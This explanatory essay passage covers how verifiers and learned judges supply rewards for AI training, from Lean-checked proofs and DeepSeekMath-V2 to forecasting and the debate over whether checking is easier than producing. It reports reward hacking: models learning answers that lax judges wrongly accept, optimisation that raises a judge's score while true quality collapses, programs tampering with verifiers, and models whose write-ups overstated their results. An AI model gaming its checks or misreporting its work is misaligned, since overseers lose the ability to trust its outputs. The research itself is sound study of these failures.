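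Some participants in the forum discussion denied that proofs are hard to verify, since one can in principle translate any proof into a formal language. Others replied that OpenAI only meant that proofs are harder to verify than numerical answers, because a program can mark a number instantly while an expert can take hours to check a proof. Both points seem right. Mathematicians nearly always come to agree on whether a proof is valid, so the Olympiad results show that a system can manage without an automatic exact check in a field with a clear standard of correctness, but they are weaker evidence about fields without one. It is also unclear how much exact checking went into the training, because neither company published its method and both models may have practised on code with tests or on problems with known answers.

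### Finding first, formalising later

Research results have followed the same pattern. The unit-distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among $n$ points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. For decades most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found better ones, and a group of outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal.

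That proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a later formalisation took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the proof uses a deep theorem that nobody had formalised. A paper can cite such a theorem in one line, but the Lean version had to include a proof of it. A system that works in Lean from the start may have to formalise such theorems for ideas that turn out to be useless, so it makes sense to explore in ordinary language and formalise only the ideas that work.

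In August 2026, an OpenAI model produced ten results on long-open problems. The model found the arguments, people used it to write them up, and it then formalised each one in Lean. Finding all ten took about $2,000 of computing at the prices of an earlier model, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI's models also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October and proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October. Each result had a Lean proof a day later, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026). In both accounts, Lean verified the arguments only after the models had found them, although the models may have been trained with feedback from Lean.

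Exact checks still seem to catch mistakes that the models miss. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a single model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has withdrawn three, all without Lean proofs. Few people can have read the rest closely, so more errors may remain among the manuscripts that Lean has not checked.

### How a learned judge supplies a reward

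DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reached gold-medal level with a published method. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts from two weaknesses of training on final answers. A model can get the right number by bad reasoning, and many proof problems have no number to check. Models trained this way still often wrote invalid proofs, and they accepted others that had obvious flaws.

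Shao and colleagues first trained a judge. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample with a *rubric*, or marking scheme. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof gets 0. The judge learned to list a proof's faults and then grade it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the mathematician's.

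The judge could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right low grade, even if it invented the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the grade. Adding its verdict to the judge's reward raised the average quality of the reviews from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, and the grades stayed as accurate as before.

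Next they trained the generator, which had to write a proof and then review it using the same rubric. Let $s$ be the judge's grade for the proof, $s'$ the generator's own grade for it, and $m$ the quality of the generator's review. Leaving out a check on the format, the reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,m .$$

The table gives the highest possible reward in six cases, with $m = 1$.

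| Judge's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator with a flawed proof gets a higher reward for grading it accurately than for calling it perfect, and the highest reward for repairing it before grading it. Without this training, a generator asked to write and review a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the judge easily found errors.

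As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the judge has to improve too. To get new training examples for it, Shao and colleagues ran the judge many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check the reported faults. If no run found a real fault, the proof counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely.

For contest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 best-rated proofs and writes eight revisions of each, using a different review for each revision. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 of its reviews, up to a maximum of 16 rounds. Human experts graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

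The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 reviews. On the other problems, the system usually found the real faults in its own proofs. The judge's false acceptance rate must therefore have been low even after heavy selection, at least on the two dozen problems from these contests.

### Why can a model judge better than it generates?

A model can train on its own judgments only if it is better at judging answers than at producing them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on simple invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, but the difference between the two abilities usually disappeared with more training. Selecting among a model's own answers can therefore help with facts it has half learned, but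 not with facts it has never seen.

When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and continued training, the models switched to producing the new answer, but when judging answers they still accepted the old one as well as the new one. A judge like this would accept outdated answers, even if it were reliable on other questions.

Small differences in a judge's instructions can also decide whether training works. Simonds and colleagues had a small model judge its own answers to the number puzzle Countdown, using four versions of the instructions. With the three looser versions, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With the strictest version, it improved by roughly 20 percent, about as much as a model trained with an exact checker.

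In a second experiment, the same small model invented its own integration problems, solved them and judged the solutions. Its score on a university integration contest rose eight points to 43 percent and then stopped rising, probably because the judge never improved. However, a judge can be weaker than the generator. GPT-4o scored 42 percent on this contest, yet training with GPT-4o as the judge raised another model from 50 to 67 percent. Integration suits this approach because checking an integral by differentiating it is much easier than finding it.

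### When the score rises and the quality falls

A system optimised against a fixed learned judge can learn to raise the judge's score without improving its answers. In 2023 Gao and colleagues optimised language models against a fixed judge that had been trained to predict which answers were good. The judge's score kept rising, but the true quality of the answers rose and then fell.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) reproduced this on a task simple enough to measure exactly: finding a short program, built from operations such as "add 1", "triple" and "square", that matched eight examples. A program's true quality was the share of examples it matched. A learned judge estimated that quality from the operations in the program, without running it. With 2,048 candidates, picking the best by running them gave an average quality of 0.83. The quality of the judge's picks peaked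 at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, barely above the 0.08 of a random program.

In a larger version with about 10 billion possible programs, a weak judge's picks levelled off instead of getting worse. A stronger judge's picks were still improving at 4,096 candidates, but at that point they reached only 59 percent of what running the programs would have achieved.

Reddy and Karmakar also tested language models as judges of Python exercises, using the real tests as the standard. As the number of candidates grew from 2 to 32, the picks of a weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, fell from 84 to 73 percent of the best achievable quality. The picks of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 86 to 82 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The most overrated of 32 programs typically scored 0.53 higher than it deserved, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though none of the candidates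 was an attempt to fool the judge.

Reinforcement learning did more damage. When a model trained against a fixed learned judge, the judge's score rose while the reward from running the programs fell by 90 percent. Updating the judge with real test results for a tenth of the programs kept the true reward six times as high as with the fixed judge. Updating it with another language model's judgments helped less, so the benefit came at least partly from the real results. Exact checks on a small share of outputs can therefore keep a learned judge useful even when checking all of them is impractical.

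### What does an imperfect judge cost?

Reddy and Karmakar also derived a formula for picking the best of $N$ candidates with a judge whose scores only correlate with the truth. Let $G$ be a candidate's true quality and $P$ the judge's score, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, then

$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

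where $Z$ is noise unrelated to the score. Picking the candidate with the highest score does nothing to raise $Z$, so the expected quality of the pick is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{pick}}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(P_1,\dots,P_N)\right] \approx \rho\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

A judge with $\rho = 0.5$ thus provides half the benefit of a perfect one. In a simulation with 20,000 trials and 4,096 candidates, it provided 50.2 percent.

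A poor judge can match a perfect one if it has many more candidates to choose from. When the perfect judge picks from $N$ candidates and $N$ is large, the poor judge needs about $N^{1/\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between its scores and the candidates' true quality. For $\rho = 0.5$, that is $N^4$. This approximation is much too high when $N$ is small. With $N = 4$ and the same $\rho$, it gives 256 candidates, while the exact formula gives about 31.

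The formula predicts that quality rises more slowly with a poor judge but never falls, so it cannot explain what Gao and colleagues found. It also failed on real judges. In the larger program task, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 provided 32 percent of the benefit, while the language models provided 74 percent with a correlation of about 0.12. Ordinary correlation measures how well the scores fit overall, but selection depends only on which candidate comes first.

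Reddy and Karmakar therefore replaced it with a correlation based on the candidates' ranks. This predicted the language models' results with a typical error of 4 percent. It worked less well on the artificial programs, where the judge's errors followed patterns that no single correlation can describe.

### Combining weak judges

Several weak judges can do better than one if their errors differ. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) used 33 of them to choose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The judges varied greatly in accuracy, so giving the better ones more weight beat a plain average by up to 11 percentage points. But finding the right weights normally requires many questions with known answers.

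Their method, Weaver, estimates each judge's accuracy mostly from how often the judges agree. Suppose three judges make independent errors and are equally reliable on right and wrong answers. If judges $i$ and $j$ are right with probabilities $a_i$ and $a_j$, they agree with probability

$$\tfrac12\bigl(1+(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)\bigr).$$

If the first and second judges agree on 74 percent of answers, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent, the three equations give accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent, assuming each judge is better than chance. This calculation doesn't require any known correct answers. Weaver solves a more general version of these equations and uses a few labelled examples to estimate how often answers are right.

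With Weaver, the Llama model averaged 87.7 percent on a set of reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini, a model specially trained to reason. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a small model to imitate the combined judges. It kept nearly all of the accuracy and cut the computation needed for verification by up to 99.97 percent. Weaver's main weakness is that it assumes the judges' errors are independent. Language models often accept the same wrong answers, and the method can count these shared errors as accuracy.

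### Judging one step at a time

A judge can also check each step of an argument before the generator continues. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the generator gets each right one time in ten. Without these checks, one complete attempt in 10 billion succeeds. If a perfect judge checks every step and the generator retries each step until it passes, the solution takes about 100 attempts at single steps.

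*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learned judge can produce this kind of improvement, and that wrongly accepted steps determine how often the final argument is wrong. If the judge in the example accepts one in every 100 wrong steps, about 92 percent of accepted steps are right, and only 42 percent of finished solutions contain no error. Wrongly rejected steps only lead to extra tries.

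A judge that must never accept a wrong step has to reject everything it is unsure about. Balcan and colleagues show that allowing one more wrong acceptance during training can sometimes prevent an arbitrarily large number of wrong rejections. They also show that a judge should train on the arguments that its own decisions lead to, because each rejection changes what the generator writes next. Their theorems fit proofs much better than business plans, because they assume that each step can be judged from what came before, and that either an expert can point out the first wrong step or good solutions are available to stand in for the expert.

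### Forecasting and research

Forecasting questions are eventually settled, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was a good one. A common way to score a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose events have a true chance of 60 percent, and one forecaster always says 60 percent while another always says 70. The first does better by only 0.01 per question on average, while luck shifts the difference on each question by about ten times as much, so it would take nearly 400 questions to tell the two apart reliably.

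AI systems have caught up with good human forecasters despite this slow and noisy feedback. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. Developers don't always have to wait for events, because they can test their systems on past questions whose answers the systems have not seen.

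The quality of a research idea is harder to determine, because experts disagree about it and testing the idea can take months. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' choice 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. With so few pairs, 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

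Models do much better when they can run experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. The two results are compatible, because an experiment can correct a bad guess, whereas in *TASTE* the model had to predict an expert's opinion without feedback.

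But feedback from experiments is not always enough. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. The models could measure whether a method worked, so their main difficulty was probably inventing a good one. Opus 5.5 is also a different model and faced different tasks, so the two studies don't show how much each of these factors mattered.

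### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

If training on mathematics and code also made models better at other work, the lack of exact verifiers elsewhere would matter less. OpenAI's account of its 2025 Olympiad model gives this idea some support. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek wrote that the model had received very little training specific to the Olympiad, and that the same reinforcement learning system lay behind the company's general-purpose agent and its strong result in a programming contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). This evidence is weak because the training data are secret, contest programs are also easy to check, and OpenAI could have used the same system separately for each kind of task.

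Shao and colleagues, however, found that models trained on final answers did very well in contests graded only on the answer but remained unreliable at writing and judging proofs, a closely related skill. DeepSeek had to train that skill separately, using grades from mathematicians.

The results on *TASTE* are also hard to reconcile with broad transfer. OpenAI's models improved enormously at mathematics during 2026, yet GPT-6.2 Astra could not pick the proposals that experts preferred. The progress in forecasting may reflect transfer, but better search tools or training on past questions could equally explain it. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Understanding AI raised the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models with and without checkable tasks and then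 compared them on work that only people can judge, so the evidence for broad transfer remains weak.

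## What made verification cheap in each domain?

If skill at checkable tasks doesn't reliably carry over to other work, what AI can do in that work depends partly on whether people can build checks for it that take little effort to run. Such checks came about in different ways in games, formal proofs, mathematical constructions and software.

| Domain | What the verifier checks | Cost of one check | Is a pass a proof? | Graded feedback? | Who paid to build it | Distance from the aim |
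|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | who won a finished game | a tiny fraction of a second | yes, of the result | no, only win, draw or loss | players who settled the rules over centuries | none for winning, large for judging a single move |
| Lean proofs | every step of a formal proof | seconds for most proofs, minutes or more for the longest | yes, unless the kernel has a bug | no | Lean's developers and Mathlib's contributors | none if the formal statement is right |
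| Scored constructions | whether an object has a property, and how large or good it is | about a second for a cap set, up to 100 hours of computing for some AlphaEvolve tasks | yes for the object, if the arithmetic is exact, but not that it is the best | yes | the researchers who pose the problem, often in a few hours | small for a record, large for a general theorem |
| Tested code | outputs on chosen inputs | milliseconds to minutes | no | partly, by the share of tests passed | the developers who wrote the tests | often large |

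A slow check can still be practical if the generator is good enough to need few candidates. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate one AlphaEvolve candidate, because the system needs only thousands of candidates. At 100 hours each, 5,000 checks would take one machine 57 years, or 3,000 machines a week. FunSearch needed about a million samples, which would take one machine more than 11,000 years at the same rate.

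Even a check that takes little computation per candidate can slow down a whole system. *RLVP* (2026) describes theorem-proving experiments in which the GPU sat nearly idle while CPUs ran the proof kernel on each step. Running many copies of the verifier for each GPU solves this problem because the checks don't depend on one another.

These checks can also work on problems that nobody has solved. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own check from problems that a computer can mark only by using a known answer. An answer key is useful for training, but nobody has one for an open conjecture. The hidden tests in SWE-bench fall in between, since most exist only because a developer had already fixed the bug.

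### Rules that define success

The rules of Go define what counts as winning, and there is no other standard to capture, so a program that applies them correctly can't misjudge who won. This explains why the check is exact and so close to the aim, but not why it takes little computation. The rules of chess also define the best moves in every position, yet in most positions nobody can work out what they are.

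Rules can also define success by something people have to measure. In football, a goal counts if the whole ball crosses the line, and officials may need cameras to settle a close case. AlphaZero avoids this problem because the computer holds the complete game state in memory.

With a simulated robot, the computer also holds the complete state, but that state represents something outside the computer. The simulator's rules determine exactly whether the simulated robot stays upright, and the calculation may take very little time. A real robot could still fall, because a real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one. Some quick checks need no rules. For example, trying a key in a lock takes a second and shows whether it fits.

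### Steps that can be checked one at a time

Lean's kernel checks each step of a proof separately, so the work grows roughly in line with the proof's length, except for steps that require long calculations. Checking a reasonably short proof therefore takes little compute.

Some proofs consist of simple steps but are far too long to check, such as a proof that a chess move wins against every defence. A proof that a construction is the best possible can also be too long.

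Checking each step of a proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the starting assumptions. Double-entry bookkeeping has a similar limit. It tests every transaction against a few fixed rules, but a fraudulent company's books can still balance when its warehouse is empty. Pure mathematicians choose their own axioms and definitions, so they don't have to check them against the physical world. They only have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they meant.

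A fast check does not have to follow the steps that led to the answer. For example, the cap set checker tests only the set itself, regardless of how FunSearch found it.

### Finite objects with computable properties

A proposed cap set is a finite list, so a program can check whether it contains a line. But "computable" only means that some program would eventually finish. A program could also, in principle, determine whether a cap set of 513 eight-digit strings exists by trying every possible set, but there are far too many to try.

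Even for a single object, how long a check takes depends on the property being checked. FunSearch's evaluator was fast partly because the pattern it had to rule out, a line, has only three strings. Directly checking that a network of 1,000 people has no ten who are all friends with one another would mean examining every group of ten, and there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ of them. Programs can skip most of these groups in many networks, but no known method stays fast on every network as the groups get larger.

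Other finite objects have properties that no program can determine exactly from a description. To learn how strong a new alloy is, for example, somebody has to make a sample and pull it apart, or rely on a simulation that gives only an estimate. Novikov and colleagues therefore exclude from AlphaEvolve's scope any task that requires manual experiments. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to define, such as the simplicity of a program, but those grades are inexact.

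### Running the candidate itself

Software is easier to verify than an alloy because a computer can run the program itself instead of a model of it. A run usually takes very little time.

Each run of a program checks only one input, and a program that accepts inputs of any length has infinitely many possible inputs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Formal verifiers such as Verus avoid this limit by rejecting any program they cannot prove correct, including some that are correct. They do this without running the program, so a low-compute check on code doesn't have to involve execution.

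Running a candidate program is also less informative when its effects lie outside the computer. An autopilot program can run on a test machine, but testing its landings requires a simulator or a real aircraft. A program that runs on the same machine as its verifier may be able to interfere with the verifier, as some of the GPU routines did.

### Verifiers that people had already paid for

The cost of a check has two parts. Let $F$ be the fixed cost of building the verifier, $c$ the cost of running it once and $N$ the number of candidates it checks. The average cost per candidate is

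$$\frac{F}{N}+c.$$

Suppose a developer spends two days writing tests, at a cost of 1,000 dollars, and each run costs a tenth of a cent. Checking a single patch then costs 1,000 dollars, but checking 10,000 patches costs about 10 cents per patch. When somebody else has already paid for the tests, the AI developer pays only the tenth of a cent per run.

AI researchers did not have to invent the rules of Go, write Mathlib or build the test suites of open-source projects, but they seldom inherited everything they needed. DeepMind could use Lean's kernel as it was, but still had to translate AlphaProof's exercises into Lean. Researchers also have to do more formalization whenever a proof enters an area that Mathlib doesn't cover, as OpenAI's proof about unit distances did.

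Past spending is neither sufficient nor always necessary to make a check cheap. Medicine has spent heavily on hospitals, registries and rules for clinical trials, but testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years still takes five years. An evaluator for a new mathematical construction may take an afternoon to write, because the definition already specifies what to compute.

### Wei's five conditions

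Wei breaks his "verifier's law" down into five properties that make a task easier to train on:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

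His main reason is that a neural network learns most when training can take many steps and each step carries a lot of information. He predicts that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved within a few years.

Not every system in the table needs all five properties. Lean and the rules of Go give no continuous reward. Wei allows for this by averaging yes-or-no results over many examples, and AlphaZero and AlphaProof get graded feedback from their value networks. Wei calls AlphaEvolve perhaps the greatest public example of exploiting easy verification, but its slower evaluations take far longer than a few seconds. Experts also need much longer than a few seconds to mark olympiad proofs written in ordinary language, yet models learned to write them.

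All five properties together may not be enough. Reversing SHA-256 has them all, including a way to rank guesses, but the ranking doesn't help find a better guess. This example doesn't contradict the law, which covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". But that condition makes the prediction hard to refute, because one can always suppose that an unsolved problem has no feasible solution. The fifth property would be more useful if it required high-scoring candidates to be good starting points for better ones.

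The fourth property treats random errors and exploitable ones alike, although exploitable errors do far more harm in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, warns that a model can still game a verifiable reward. One of its examples is the F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. The score is objective, instant and free of randomness, but it can reward a wrong answer. If the right answer is "7 May 1915" and a model writes "8 May 1915", two of the three words match and the score is 0.67.

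The guide rates the gap between check and goal as low for drawing a box around an object in an image, medium for answering questions by searching, and high for filling in web forms, where a model can collect partial rewards for individual fields or review steps. It also counts tests among the safe checks, which seems fair for programming contests. But wrong patches passed the tests in SWE-bench, so whether tests are safe seems to depend heavily on who wrote them and why.

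Reddy and Karmakar use a shorter list of three requirements. A verifier should be sound, it should take few resources to run, and a generator trained against it should not be able to systematically earn rewards for false claims. They argue that such verifiers exist only where there are proof kernels, program execution or game rules. An exact verifier meets the third requirement by definition. Program execution meets it only for claims about the inputs that were run, and only if the program can't tamper with the measurement.

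### Is checking generally easier than producing?

One of Wei's examples of easy verification is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build, though any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can see whether photographs load, but it is much harder to determine whether the site leaks private messages. Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, disagree about which kind of check is typical.

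In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that people could not verify important work proposed by a powerful AI, such as AI safety research. Christiano thought this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He did not argue for this in detail, or for most of the post's other disagreements. If he is right, people could hand much safety research to AI systems and check the results.

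Wentworth named this as the main source of his differences with Christiano in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). His first examples are household goods. He expects that if he researched his keyboard or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults because buyers don't know what to look for. He expects people who delegate safety research to be in the same position as these buyers.

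Wentworth says that even with enough computing power to simulate him in perfect detail, he could not write a program that determines which refrigerator is best by his own long-term values. If an AI gave him a formal proof that one refrigerator was best, he could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right. He also expects that fully specifying a piece of code for a contractor would take at least as much work as writing the code.

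Several commenters on the post objected. Two said it misdescribes Christiano, who did not reply there. One pointed out that "easier" doesn't mean "easy", so hidden faults in a refrigerator count against Christiano's claim only if finding them would take more effort than building a better refrigerator from scratch. Another noted that he can tell whether a chair is comfortable without being able to make one. Wentworth answered that a single property can block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they can't verify it. He added that when people can outsource everything that is easy to check, the hard-to-check properties become the main bottleneck.

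Much of this disagreement arises because the two posts make different comparisons. Christiano compares the effort of checking with the effort of producing, whereas Wentworth's examples compare the effort of checking with what the buyer can manage. A team takes years to design a refrigerator. Finding out which of ten models lasts longest might take 15 years of use, or perhaps a few weeks in a good laboratory, but the buyer has only an afternoon. Checking can therefore be much easier than producing and still be impractical for the buyer. The remaining dispute is about how often this is true of the properties that matter most, which is a factual question, and neither post measures it.

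For the systems in the table, even Christiano's version would not be enough. Suppose a scientific paper takes a year to write and a day to review. Reviewing is hundreds of times faster than writing, but a search through a million candidate papers would still take a reviewer more than 2,700 years. The reviewer would also have to make almost no mistakes, as any verifier must in a long search.

Verification is also easier when the generator has to supply the evidence. A generator can stick to cases it can handle, while a verifier may have to deal with any case it is given. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but someone who receives only the product may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the sender includes the two primes, the check is quick. Lean applies this principle to all of mathematics by rejecting any theorem submitted without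 a complete proof. It therefore also rejects true statements and good ideas that nobody has managed to formalise, a kind of loss that Reddy and Karmakar call a "legibility tax".

### What a new field can build

People who want easy checks in another field can copy several of these features. They can agree on definitions, record each case completely in a computer, write tests and build shared libraries. They can also require every candidate to come with evidence that a program can check. All of this takes work, but they do most of it once and can then reuse it for any number of candidates.

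A field can start training models without an exact verifier. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training with checks that can reliably reject some bad answers but cannot certify good ones. For example, a program can easily check whether a school timetable puts a teacher in two rooms at once, even if nobody can define the best timetable. Where such rules are hard to write down, the paper uses a language model to look for specific errors instead of judging the whole answer, because showing one error is easier than showing that there are none. *RLVP* similarly recommends using reliable checks to penalise violations of a field's rules. Its researchers had to identify the penalties by hand, so each new field requires its own up-front work.

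Other features belong to the subject, and effort can't change them. A five-year medical outcome takes five years to observe. A claim that has no short certificate can't be given one, and similar guesses at a SHA-256 input don't produce similar outputs. If a family doesn't know what it wants from its refrigerator, a better program can't settle the question.

It isn't always clear in advance which kind of obstacle a field faces. For most of the history of mathematics, only experts could check a proof, and that might have looked permanent. Formal logic, followed by decades of work on proof assistants, let computers check proofs too, because a proof depends only on its axioms and definitions. Reddy and Karmakar give "this drug target is promising" as an example of a claim that nobody knows how to formalise in the same way. Researchers can replace it with a claim that a computer can score, such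 as that a molecule binds strongly to the target in a simulation. They can then check millions of molecules, but one that scores well may still do nothing for a patient.
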